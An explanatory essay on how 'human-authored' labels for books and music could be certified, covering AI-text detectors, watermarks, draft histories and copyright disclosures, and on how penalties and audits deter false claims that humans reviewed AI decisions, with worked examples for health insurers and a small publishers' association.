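There is demand for some kind of check. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 87 percent thought a human-made guarantee would increase readers' trust, but 64 percent said their publication had no reliable way to detect unauthorised AI use. These figures come from Ponsford (2026), *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, which announces Press Gazette's own product meant to meet this demand.

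The Guild is the most specific about the consequences of lying. An author who puts the mark on AI-generated text breaches her licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may owe damages. A clause also lets the Guild make her notify every distributor and customer who may have received the book, according to *Dear Author, Are You Human?* on Writer Beware, a blog that investigates services sold to writers.

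The Guild says the risks of misuse "will most certainly" outweigh the benefits. Whether they do depends on how often the Guild catches misuse. It relies on its own monitoring and on reports from authors and readers, who rarely have more than a suspicion. The Guild also says enforcement can cost six figures. At $10 a title, it would need fees from 10,000 books to pay for $100,000 of legal work.

### Where help becomes authorship

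The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* assures readers that an author wrote the book "without the use of generative artificial intelligence", but it allows authors to use generative AI for research, brainstorming and outlining.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a plot, characters and chapter outlines, then writes every sentence herself. She seems to qualify for certification in Canada, because the AI generated none of her text. In the United States, the Authors Guild's answer changed during 2026. In June, it allowed AI outlining as long as the outlining was preparatory and no AI-generated text appeared in the book. By late November, it accepted AI outlining only "at a very high level", and said that using AI to develop characters and plot fell outside the spirit of the label.

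The stricter rule is probably closer to what most readers expect, but it is harder to enforce. The Guild's definition still covers only the text, so the novelist may have violated the spirit of the licence without breaching its terms. Examining her finished book could not expose her either, because she wrote the sentences herself.

The Guild's newer rule on editing is easier to apply. In June, the Guild suggested asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim co-authorship, but two copyright lawyers might disagree about that. It now lets AI correct individual words but not rewrite whole sentences. It still allows a trivial amount of AI text without giving a percentage.

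Some commercial services use percentages. Writer Beware describes two of them. Verify My Writing offers a seal to books with a "human score" of at least 95. Authortegrity, now on hold, classified a book as human-authored if a person had written at least half of it. If both services measured the share of human text exactly, an 80,000-word novel could contain up to 4,000 AI-written words under the first rule and up to 40,000 under the second.

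The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a translator can certify her translation without vouching for the original, so a human translation of an AI-written novel could carry the label. The Guild also treats a translation as a separate work, so the mark on a human-written novel doesn't cover a machine translation of it. A buyer therefore needs to know which text the mark refers to.

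The Musical Form Institute's Certificate of Embodied Production for music rules out much more than generative AI. It also excludes recordings in which software has corrected the pitch or moved the notes onto an exact beat. A recording would fail if the producer had used software to fix one flat note, although most listeners would say that a human sang the song.

The Canadian union won't advise authors on whether their books qualify, since only the authors know how they worked. This is fair to the union's small staff, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the person with the most to gain. A label could avoid many disputes over what qualifies by describing how the book was written. "The author wrote every sentence and used AI for the outline" would fit on a copyright page, and a former assistant or a saved chat could prove it false.

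### A promise, a check or a contract

John Degen, who helped set up the Canadian scheme, thinks that people who demand proof have misunderstood the label. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), in his newsletter, The Book (and Bird) Room, he calls his own declaration a promise to his readers. He says he has years of drafts to support it but no interest in a contest to prove he is human. He also objects to people feeding other writers' books into detectors without permission, and observes that many of the early accusations targeted emerging authors of colour who had won prizes or contracts.

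His position has advantages. A promise costs almost nothing, and it doesn't exclude a writer who works in longhand or has lost her old files. An author with loyal readers also has a reputation to protect. But those readers may not need a label. A label matters more to someone choosing between two unfamiliar authors online, who has no reason to trust either author's promise.

Writer Beware calls honour-system certifications "deceptive by their very nature", because the public will assume somebody verified the claim. The complaint is partly about wording, and printing "the author declares" on the label would answer much of it. Degen doesn't claim that the label proves anything, but his union, in its announcement, refers to members who "certify" their books.

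In the music business, Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the company HeartMuLa, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that more people will be tempted to lie about a "human-first" label as it becomes more valuable. Zhu proposes that a neutral body define the term and that musicians declare how they made each track when they upload it to a distributor, which could close the account of anyone who lied. The declaration would have to be detailed, because "AI was involved" could mean that a tool adjusted the final sound or that the lead singer was synthetic.

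Jeffrey Anthony, director of the Musical Form Institute, replies in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that a distributor can't close accounts on suspicion. It would need investigators, standards of evidence, an appeals process and perhaps lawyers, and the musician could move to another distributor. Anthony wants independent certification instead, which his institute offers. He has an obvious interest, but he is right that a declaration becomes expensive to enforce once somebody disputes it.

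A third approach is to ask for disclosure of AI use. Austrian publishers rejected a general AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure, according to Entangled Text, whose publisher sells AI writing software. *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) reports that Coach House Books in Toronto similarly asks its writers to be open about AI-generated material.

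A publisher is much better placed than a reader to enforce honesty, because it can meet the author, ask for drafts and withhold payment. Its contract can also include details that a sticker leaves out. But readers never see the contract, and a publisher that discovers AI text in a book that is selling well has a reason to keep quiet.

The Guild defends its declarations by comparing them to ordinary publishing contracts, in which authors guarantee that their work is original and publishers don't verify it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a writer whose work is plagiarised has good reason to notice and sue, but when a chatbot writes a novel, there is usually nobody else with a claim to the sentences.

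### What a detector measures

AI-text detectors mostly work in one of two ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their prose is often more evenly predictable than a person's. Developers train other detectors to distinguish human from AI writing, using large numbers of passages whose origin is known.

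A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses a cut-off. A higher cut-off means fewer false accusations against honest authors, but it also lets more AI text through. The detector looks for traces in the finished text of how it was written. A person who writes plain, formulaic prose may leave traces similar to an AI's, and an editor can remove some of them from an AI draft.

Editing is the hardest problem for a certifier because a dishonest author is unlikely to submit an unedited chatbot draft. She may rewrite the AI's sentences or alternate them with her own. A single score for the whole book then doesn't accurately describe either her writing or the AI's.

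OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". Some people in publishing believe the tools have improved a great deal since then. Writer Beware cites the industry analyst Jane Friedman, who considers Pangram the leader and credits it with breakthroughs in accuracy. But Coach House's editorial director told McGrath that the existing tools aren't reliable, and in late November 2026 the Guild still knew of no "truly reliable" test. The organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, chose not to rely on general detectors when they punished reviewers for using AI.

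Press Gazette's announcement included no accuracy or false-alarm rates for MadeByHumans, as Abu-Fadel points out. Even good published rates might not apply to the books a certifier receives. The certifier should run its own trial with manuscripts like those it receives, including AI drafts that people have spent several hours editing. A trial that used only raw AI text would overestimate the detector's accuracy, much as a test with easy planted errors would overestimate a doctor's ability to catch mistakes.

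### Ten thousand manuscripts

Suppose a certifier receives 10,000 manuscripts, and AI wrote 5 percent of them. Its detector flags 90 percent of the AI-written manuscripts and 1 percent of the human ones. It will correctly flag 450 of the 500 AI manuscripts and wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 human ones. About one in six of the 545 flags is therefore wrong, and the other 50 AI manuscripts get the human-made label.

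This result is quite good for readers, because the share of AI-written books falls from 5 percent of all submissions to about 0.5 percent of those with the label. But it could be a disaster for the 95 honest authors, because suspicion alone can do serious damage. Waring (2026) recounts in *Should we label books as written by humans?* that Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication over suspected AI use, though Ballard denies using AI.

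The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many authors cheat. If AI wrote only 1 percent of the manuscripts, the same detector, with the same error rates, would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of the authors it flagged would be innocent.

A certifier might try to improve the result by combining detectors, as MadeByHumans does. With two detectors of the same quality that make their mistakes independently, the results for the 10,000 manuscripts would be as follows.

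| | One detector | Two, and either can flag | Two, and both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written manuscripts flagged | 450 | 495 | 405 |
| Human manuscripts flagged | 95 | 189 | 1 |
| AI-written manuscripts certified | 50 | 5 | 95 |

In the last column, false accusations nearly disappear, but there are 45 more undeserved labels. The improvement will be smaller in practice because two programs trained on similar texts are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If one misclassifies an author's work because of its style, the other may well do the same.

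The 90 percent detection rate may not last either. If editing halves it to 45 percent, one detector misses 275 AI-written manuscripts instead of 50. An author can also buy access to the same detector and revise until her book passes. The certifier would then mainly catch authors who hadn't tested their manuscripts first.

A detector is much more useful for deciding which books to investigate. Suppose properly examining an author's drafts costs $500. Examining 500 manuscripts chosen at random would cost $250,000 and find about 25 that AI had written. Examining the 545 that the detector flagged would cost $272,500, or about $27 for each of the 10,000 submissions, and would find 450 that AI had written. The 95 honest authors would have to produce their drafts, but would not lose the label because of a score. The certifier would still need to examine a small random sample of the unflagged books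 to estimate how many AI-written books the detector misses.

### Marks left by AI systems

Watermarks are more precise than ordinary detectors because the AI company deliberately adds them to the text. A language model writes by choosing each word from several plausible ones. In one type of watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half differently for each word, and the model favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

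Heavy editing can hide a watermark in a paragraph but leave it detectable in a book. In 200 words written by a human, about 100 should come from the favoured halves. If a watermarked passage of the same length has 130, the probability of getting that many by luck is less than one in 50,000. If an editor then replaces half the words, the expected count falls to 115. Human text reaches that count by luck about one time in 50, which is far too often to justify an accusation. But a 2,000-word chapter edited just as heavily should contain about 1,150 favoured words, too many to be plausibly explained by luck.

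OpenAI is introducing an invisible watermark called Textgrain for suitable text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, according to an October 2026 notice beside Hesse's article. The watermark will help a certifier check only authors who use those products there. Others can use a model from a company that adds no watermark, or run an openly available model on their own computer without one.

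A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If half of the 500 AI-written manuscripts carry a detectable watermark and the certifier rejects those, the AI-written share falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent (250 of the remaining 9,750). But if dishonest authors learn which tools leave no watermark, a missing watermark will soon be almost useless as evidence.

A watermark can also mislead when it is present. If an author asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her chapter and it returns the whole chapter as new output, the text could carry a watermark even though she wrote nearly every word. The certifier should treat the watermark as a reason to ask for her earlier draft.

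Content credentials record where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to an image, recording or document. The history can show which camera or program created the file and what edits followed.

The signature makes a file's history hard to alter, but the file can easily lose that history. A screenshot of a picture or a retyped page is a new file without the old credentials, so most files without credentials involve no deception. A genuine credential can also mislead. A photographer can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and a writer can type out a chatbot's chapter in a program that accurately records every keystroke.

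VerifiedHuman joined C2PA as a contributor member in 2026. Membership may help VerifiedHuman adopt C2PA's standard, but it does not attach a signed history to any member's work.

### Drafts

A writing history comes closer to what readers want to know. It may include outlines, drafts, an editor's notes and a software record of when each passage appeared. The drafts of a novel written by a person usually show false starts and revisions, such as a character who disappears after the third draft or a chapter that the author moved twice. If the record shows 90,000 polished words appearing in one afternoon, the author should at least have to explain where they came from.

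The date of a draft can matter more than its contents. The Canadian union accepts only books published since 2020, because machine-written books were extremely rare before then. For the same reason, a reliably dated 2019 draft would matter a lot in a dispute like Thélyson Orélien's. An author can change the date on her own computer, so a copy she emailed to her publisher at the time is better evidence.

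For new books, a writing history is easier to fake because software agents can type a novel over several months, with pauses, mistakes and deleted scenes. Even when a person did the typing, the history doesn't show whether she composed the sentences or copied AI output from her phone.

Other people's records are harder for an author to invent than her own. An editor can confirm that they argued about the ending in March and that a new version arrived in May. A certifier could also ask the author why she cut a character, then compare her answer with the drafts and the editor's account. Someone who carefully reworked an AI manuscript may still pass, because she will know it well. But she will also have done a lot of the work herself, and if she did enough, the dispute is again about how much help the label permits.

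Draft histories shouldn't be compulsory for everyone. Drafts can contain private material, and some honest authors delete theirs or write by hand. If a certifier treated missing drafts as proof of guilt, it would punish people for not keeping evidence that nobody told them they would need. The certifier could announce the requirement in advance for new books and accept other evidence, such as letters or an editor's testimony, for old ones.

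### Telling the Copyright Office

American authors may also have to tell the government about their use of AI. The US Copyright Office protects only the human-authored parts of a work. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) explains that an applicant must disclose any appreciable amount of AI-generated material and distinguish it from her own contribution. The duty also applies to works she has already registered. If she doesn't disclaim the AI material, the Office can cancel the registration.

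Suppose an author writes twelve chapters of a guidebook and has AI generate the other eight. If she registers the copyright honestly, she can claim only the twelve she wrote, so less of the book is protected. That gives her a motive to claim all twenty, and the Copyright Office relies on her to disclose the AI. Registration is therefore another declaration by the author, and a publisher shouldn't present it as proof that a person wrote the book.

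A copyright application can still help a certifier, because the Authors Guild bases its limit on AI text on the Copyright Office's guidance. An author who disclaims eight AI-written chapters on her application and then claims the Guild's Human Authored mark has contradicted herself in writing. The certifier could ask every applicant for a copy of her copyright application and compare it with her claim to the mark. This check would catch only careless liars, but it takes very little work.

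A false copyright claim can also be exposed in a lawsuit, a risk that a false label usually doesn't carry. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over copying. If the guidebook's author sues a rival for copying one of the eight chapters, the rival's lawyers will want to show that AI wrote that chapter, and they can ask the court to make her hand over her drafts and chat records.

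## Penalties and a complete scheme worked through

An author who falsely labels a book as human-written mainly risks losing the label, but similar lies about human review in medicine have led to prison. Rajashahker Reddy, a radiologist in Atlanta, ran a company that interpreted X-rays and scans for hospitals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes how he signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months, almost 290 a day, but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Assistants who weren't qualified to interpret the images had prepared most of the reports. Employees signed dozens of reports with his password while he was on planes without internet access.

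When investigators demanded records showing who had opened which images, Reddy told employees to destroy them and invent new ones. A judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution. Becker's Hospital Review's *NJ couple sentenced to prison for forging physician signatures* describes a couple sentenced to 100 and 78 months in prison over diagnostic tests that no licensed physician had interpreted. The owner of a Maryland X-ray company got ten years for a fraud that included X-rays no radiologist had reviewed, according to AuntMinnie's *Md. x-ray provider sentenced to 10 years for fraud*.

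AI was not the central issue in any of these cases. No American court seems to have issued a final judgment yet against a company that falsely said a person had reviewed an AI system's decisions. The closest lawsuit is against UnitedHealth, a large health insurer, which told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. Patients and their families allege that a program called nH Predict actually decided how much care to cover after a serious illness, and that employees who didn't follow it risked losing their jobs.

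The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract. The contract claim survived because it rests on UnitedHealth's own sentence about physicians, so the court only has to decide whether the company kept its promise. UnitedHealth replies in a *Joint Status Report* (2025) that physicians, not AI, made the decisions.

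The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows what evidence an outsider can get by suing. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff, and how its internal AI Review Board supervised the program. It does not have to hand over the source code. Georgetown Law's list of filings runs to 18 September 2026, almost three years after the suit began, and includes no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Other insurers' lawyers may decide it is safest to delete such promises, so a certifier should make a specific promise a condition of the label.

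### Four seconds of a lawyer's time

The best precedent for punishing rubber-stamping comes from debt collection. Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, used an automated system and non-lawyer staff to decide whom to sue, and filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014. Its lawyers sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case. insideARM's *CFPB Announces Consent Orders Against Law Firm and Debt Buyer* mentions one case on which, according to computer records, a lawyer spent four seconds. A district court found that the firm had broken debt-collection law by suing without "meaningful attorney involvement".

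In 2016 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, fined the firm and two partners $1 million. It also fined one of their clients, a debt buyer, $1.5 million. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 lawsuits, the penalties came to no more than $12.50 per lawsuit.

The CFPB had also acted against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm. Smith Debnam's *CFPB Penalizes Yet Another Debt Collection Law Firm* gives the penalty as $3.1 million. The CFPB alleged that the firm's court filings were deceptive because lawyers had not been meaningfully involved in them (Venable, 2016). On this theory, a signature can be a false claim of human involvement even if the document doesn't mention review, and a doctor's name at the bottom of a denial letter might be one too.

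In American Banker's *Law Firm Responds to CFPB's Legal Action*, Pressler defended its short reviews by comparing them to a doctor's quick diagnosis after a nurse has taken the patient's history and arranged the tests. Some honest work is done this way, and a certifier shouldn't treat every short review as fraud. But the CFPB found that neither the firm nor the debt buyer had looked at documents supporting the debts, so nobody had checked those documents before the lawyer's brief review.

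Penalties of this kind also depend on who runs the agency. By October 2025 the CFPB's acting director had tried to undo several earlier settlements, and the agency had cut one company's penalty to less than 3 percent of the original, according to Cornerstone Research's *Consumer Financial Enforcement After Six Months of the Trump Era CFPB* (2025).

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought twelve cases over misleading AI claims between 2024 and August 2025, by DLA Piper's (2025) count. Most concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The law firm Benesch gives the example of a "robot lawyer" whose seller never tested it against human lawyers. The same objection to unsupported claims applies to the opposite lie, passing off AI work as human. Everything-PR, a marketing news site, reports judgments of $48.6 million against one company and $18 million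 against another, but the orders suspended part of the first and most of the second because the defendants couldn't pay.

The biggest European penalty in this area is Uber's fine of almost €825 million under data-protection law, which Uber has appealed. A smaller penalty may be a more useful model because it grows with each day of delay, which gives a company a reason to produce its evidence quickly. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 for not complying with an order to explain its automated decisions, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

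### Fines for missing doctors

California's *SB 1120* (2024) forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The regulator can inspect the software and fine a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a plan could argue that a very short look counts as considering the patient's history.

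Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) explains that Arizona requires a health-care provider to review each claim independently before an insurer denies it, and that Maryland makes insurers' AI tools subject to state audit. Nebraska forbids using AI output as the "sole basis" for finding that care is unnecessary, which raises the same problem as "solely automated" in European law.

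Fines have been modest. *12 payers recently fined by states*, from Becker's, reports that the California Department of Managed Health Care fined Cigna $500,000 in October 2025 after finding that it had denied claims as not medically necessary without a physician exercising clinical judgment. The hypothetical insurer saves $750,000 a year by rubber-stamping, so a $500,000 fine wouldn't deter it even if the regulator caught it every year.

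The Anthem Blue Cross case shows the risk of setting fines too low. California had already acted against the insurer in 2009, 2019 and twice in 2024 before fining it $15 million in January 2026 over its handling of members' complaints, as Becker's reports in *California fines Anthem Blue Cross $15M over handling of member complaints*. This time the insurer must also work for four years with an independent auditor, which Neu's *DMHC Fines Blue Cross $15 Million and Assigns Third Party Monitor* describes as assigned by the regulator. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a regulator can already impose an outside auditor on a health insurer.

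Penalties for each violation would make sampling much more powerful. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes a proposal to fine insurers up to $5,000 each time AI makes the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim. At the maximum fine, a regulator would need to prove only 150 false reviews to take away the hypothetical insurer's $750,000. If an auditor examined 300 unread denials and proved that 80 percent of the reviews were false, the fines would total $1.2 million.

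### Raising the price of a lie

Some legal tools raise the penalty for lying, some raise the chance of having to pay it, and some do both.

Naming the reviewer can raise the chance of detection. Under SB 1120, the patient's doctor must receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. The doctor can then call and ask why the specialist's letter on page 40 didn't matter, which is in effect a surprise interview at no cost to the regulator. A proposed CFPB order against another law firm, Forster & Garbus, would require the firm to certify that the lawyer named on each complaint had reviewed the documents, and to dismiss pending lawsuits if it did not certify its compliance within 120 days. But a name alone is weak evidence, since Cigna's letters had one and Reddy's employees had his password.

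The burden of proof can rest on the company making the claim. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from an agency that advises the US president on technology policy, says that makers of AI systems generally should prove their systems perform as claimed. Applied to the insurer, this rule would treat a denial without evidence of review as unreviewed. Destroying the log, as Reddy tried to do, would then guarantee that the insurer loses. The rule could be harsh on an honest insurer whose computer failed, so it should cover only records that the insurer agreed in advance to keep and to copy elsewhere.

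Insiders exposed Cigna's batches, and Reddy's employees testified about the records he had told them to fake. But the more work software does, the fewer people can report a fraud. Suppose each doctor who knows about it has an independent 20 percent chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 79 percent with seven doctors and 36 percent with two.

A reward can improve those odds if it is large enough. A doctor who earns $150,000 a year and expects to be out of work for two years would lose $300,000. A reward of a tenth of the penalty would cover that loss if the penalty were $4.7 million, but not if it were $937,500. Rewards tied to the penalty also tempt people to delay reporting while the fraud grows, so the regulator should pay less for late reports.

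A public register of withdrawn certificates increases the penalty because dishonest companies lose customers, provided somebody reads it. Most policyholders won't, but an employer choosing a health plan for 5,000 people might. The register should list owners and addresses, because a business that loses its certificate can reopen under another name.

Rubber-stamping saves the insurer $750,000 in doctors' wages, but it also lets the insurer keep money it owes to patients. Requiring compensation removes that second gain. If the AI system is wrong on 5,000 of 100,000 denials and honest doctors would catch 85 percent of those errors, rubber-stamping leaves 4,250 more patients unpaid. At $350 each, the price of the test that Cigna refused to cover for Nick van Terheyden, the insurer keeps another $1.49 million before appeals. Without compensation, and with a yearly audit that detects cheating 80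 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $2.8 million instead of $937,500.

Patients find it hard to claim this money themselves. Three plaintiffs have dropped out of the Cigna case, and under the latest *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order*, the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the remaining plaintiffs can represent everyone else. A regulator could instead order an insurer that fails its audit to pay outside doctors to do every review it claimed to have done, and then to pay each patient it wrongly refused. Patients would not have to prove anything, and the reviews would cost the insurer $800,000.

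### The insurer's scheme

Suppose the insurer wants a certificate for the rewritten claim that a named doctor reads each file, decides before seeing the AI system's recommendation and can approve payment freely. Before advertising the claim, the insurer agrees to give an auditor access, let the regulator publish the result and accept the penalties. The regulator assigns the auditor at the start of the year because she has to plant errors throughout it.

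| Part of the scheme | False claim it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testable claim | A "review" that turns out to mean a click | A lie in precise words |
| Records held outside the firm | Approvals and reasons that the insurer added or changed after sending the letter | Entries that were false from the start |
| Reviewer-hours check | More reviews than the doctors had time for | Doctors who are paid but don't read |
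| 60 planted errors | Doctors who sign without reading, or can't recognise the system's mistakes | Software that finds the errors for them, and doctors who skip an occasional file |
| 400 cases reviewed again | A claim that few wrong denials get through | Very rare errors, and mistakes that both doctors make |
| Assigned auditor | A clean report from an auditor whom the insurer chose for leniency | An auditor who is careless or takes a bribe |
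| Back-checks | An auditor who invents or softens results | Evidence that the insurer faked before anyone arrived |
| Published results | An insurer that hides a failed audit and tries another certifier | Whatever the audit missed |

The reviewer-hours check should come first when the auditor examines the year's records, because a bad enough result can make the other tests unnecessary.

For the second reviews, the auditor draws 400 proposed denials at random, including those the insurer's doctors reversed. Other doctors review them blind. If they find that the system was wrong in 20, its true error rate is probably between 3.3 and 7.6 percent. The auditor can also see how many of the 20 the insurer's doctors had caught. She checks the records of all 400 cases against every condition in the claim, which more than covers the 300 denials the insurer promised to have checked.

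The 400 second reviews cost $30 each, or $12,000 in total. At $80 an hour, $30 buys 22.5 minutes of a doctor's time, enough to read a difficult file and write down reasons. The 60 planted errors cost $100 each, including a correct denial to go with each one, or $6,000 in total. The audit costs $20,000, of which $17,000 pays the auditor and $3,000 is the average cost of back-checking one audit in five at $15,000 each.

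The scheme costs $38,000 in total, or $0.38 a case. A genuine review costs $8, so an honest insurer would spend $8.38 a case. Even if the audit and back-checks averaged $54,000, the figure supposed earlier for a more expensive audit, the scheme would cost only $0.72 a case.

The scheme could cost far more per case if the AI system rarely made mistakes or the insurer proposed few denials. If the system were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the auditor might have to plant 3,000 errors to keep doctors alert. At $100 each, that would raise the cost to $3.32 a case unless she could reuse files. An insurer that proposed only 1,000 denials a year would pay $38 a case for the same tests. The NTIA reports a similar worry that compulsory AI certification could favour large companies over new ones. Small insurers would need a lighter version of the scheme or a shared audit.

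### Three insurers under audit

Suppose three insurers apply for the certificate, each with 100,000 proposed denials and an AI system that is wrong in 5 percent of them. The first is honest and employs seven doctors, who read every file. The second is careless. It pays seven doctors for the same hours, but they skim most files and let the rest of the time pass. The third is fraudulent. It employs two doctors and has a second AI model do most of the reviews under the names of seven.

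| What the auditor sees | Honest | Careless | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the review log | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours that the payroll supports | 10,500 | 10,500 | 3,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 51 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Real errors caught, of 20 in the second reviews | 17 | 8 | 19 |
| Named doctors who can discuss that morning's cases | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

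All three logs look the same, and sealing them makes no difference because nobody altered them afterwards.

The auditor certifies the honest insurer if she has set the pass mark at 45 planted errors out of 60. Doctors who normally catch 85 percent would fall below that by bad luck about 1.4 percent of the time, so an insurer that narrowly fails should get a second test before it loses anything. The published result will show that the honest insurer's doctors miss 15 percent of the wrong denials, which leaves about 750 patients a year wrongly refused. A rival without a certificate publishes no such number, and customers may wrongly conclude that it makes fewer mistakes.

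The careless insurer passes the reviewer-hours check but badly fails the planted-error test. Its doctors' true catch rate is probably between 29 and 53 percent. The auditor can't yet tell whether the doctors don't read the files or don't understand how the system fails, but she can refuse the certificate without knowing which. Showing them some files without the AI system's proposal would help her find out. The managers may not have intended this, but they had little reason to fix it, because catching 40 percent of errors instead of 85 percent leaves 2,250 more patients unpaid, which saves the insurer $787,500 at $350 each.

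The fraudulent insurer gets the best scores on both tests of accuracy, so an auditor who relied on them would certify it. The payroll records expose the fraud, since 3,000 hours is too little time for 10,000 hours of reviews, and five of the named doctors turn out to have reviewed nothing. If the insurer claims that it hired them through a staffing company, the auditor asks for the company's invoices and interviews the doctors herself. If the staffing company invoiced for imaginary hours and secretly returned the money, the fraud could pass the payroll check, but it would fail the interviews unless the company also supplied doctors willing to lie.

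The fraudulent insurer's patients receive more accurate decisions than the honest insurer's patients. The fraudulent insurer advertised review by doctors, though it could have truthfully advertised a second AI system that catches 95 percent of errors.

A fourth insurer's doctors are equally capable but leave one file in ten open on the screen without reading it. This insurer would pass the 60-error test about two times in three, though about 10,000 of its reviews a year would be false. Planting more errors would catch it more often, and so would checking the detailed records if its doctors never opened the relevant pages.

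### The same scheme for a small publisher

Suppose a publisher releases 20 novels a year and promises that a person wrote every sentence. It joins an association of 50 similar publishers that together release 1,000 new books a year. The association picks 50 of the books at random and pays an examiner $500 for each to study the drafts and question the author and editor. A second examiner repeats ten of these checks. Spread across all 1,000 books, the cost is $30 a book.

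Several parts of the insurer's scheme remain. The testable claim costs nothing, authors can deposit dated drafts with the association as they write, the publisher doesn't choose the examiner, and the association can publish every failure.

The reviewer-hours check is nearly useless here, because people write at such different speeds that only an absurd output, such as a novel every week, would stand out. Planted errors don't work on authors. If a publisher says its editors look for AI text, the association could test the editors by submitting an AI-written manuscript under an invented name, but that wouldn't test the publisher's real authors.

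The biggest loss is deterrence. If AI wrote 5 percent of the association's books and an examiner recognises 80 percent of those she sees, the 50 checks have an 87 percent chance of exposing at least one, so the association would probably learn that it had a problem. But a particular dishonest author faces only a 4 percent chance of discovery. If the lie is worth $10,000 to the author, the penalty would have to exceed $250,000 to deter her, which few novelists could pay and few publishers would put in a contract.

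The association can narrow the gap by examining every book that reaches a major prize shortlist, where a lie may be worth far more than $10,000. It can also require authors who lied to return their advances.
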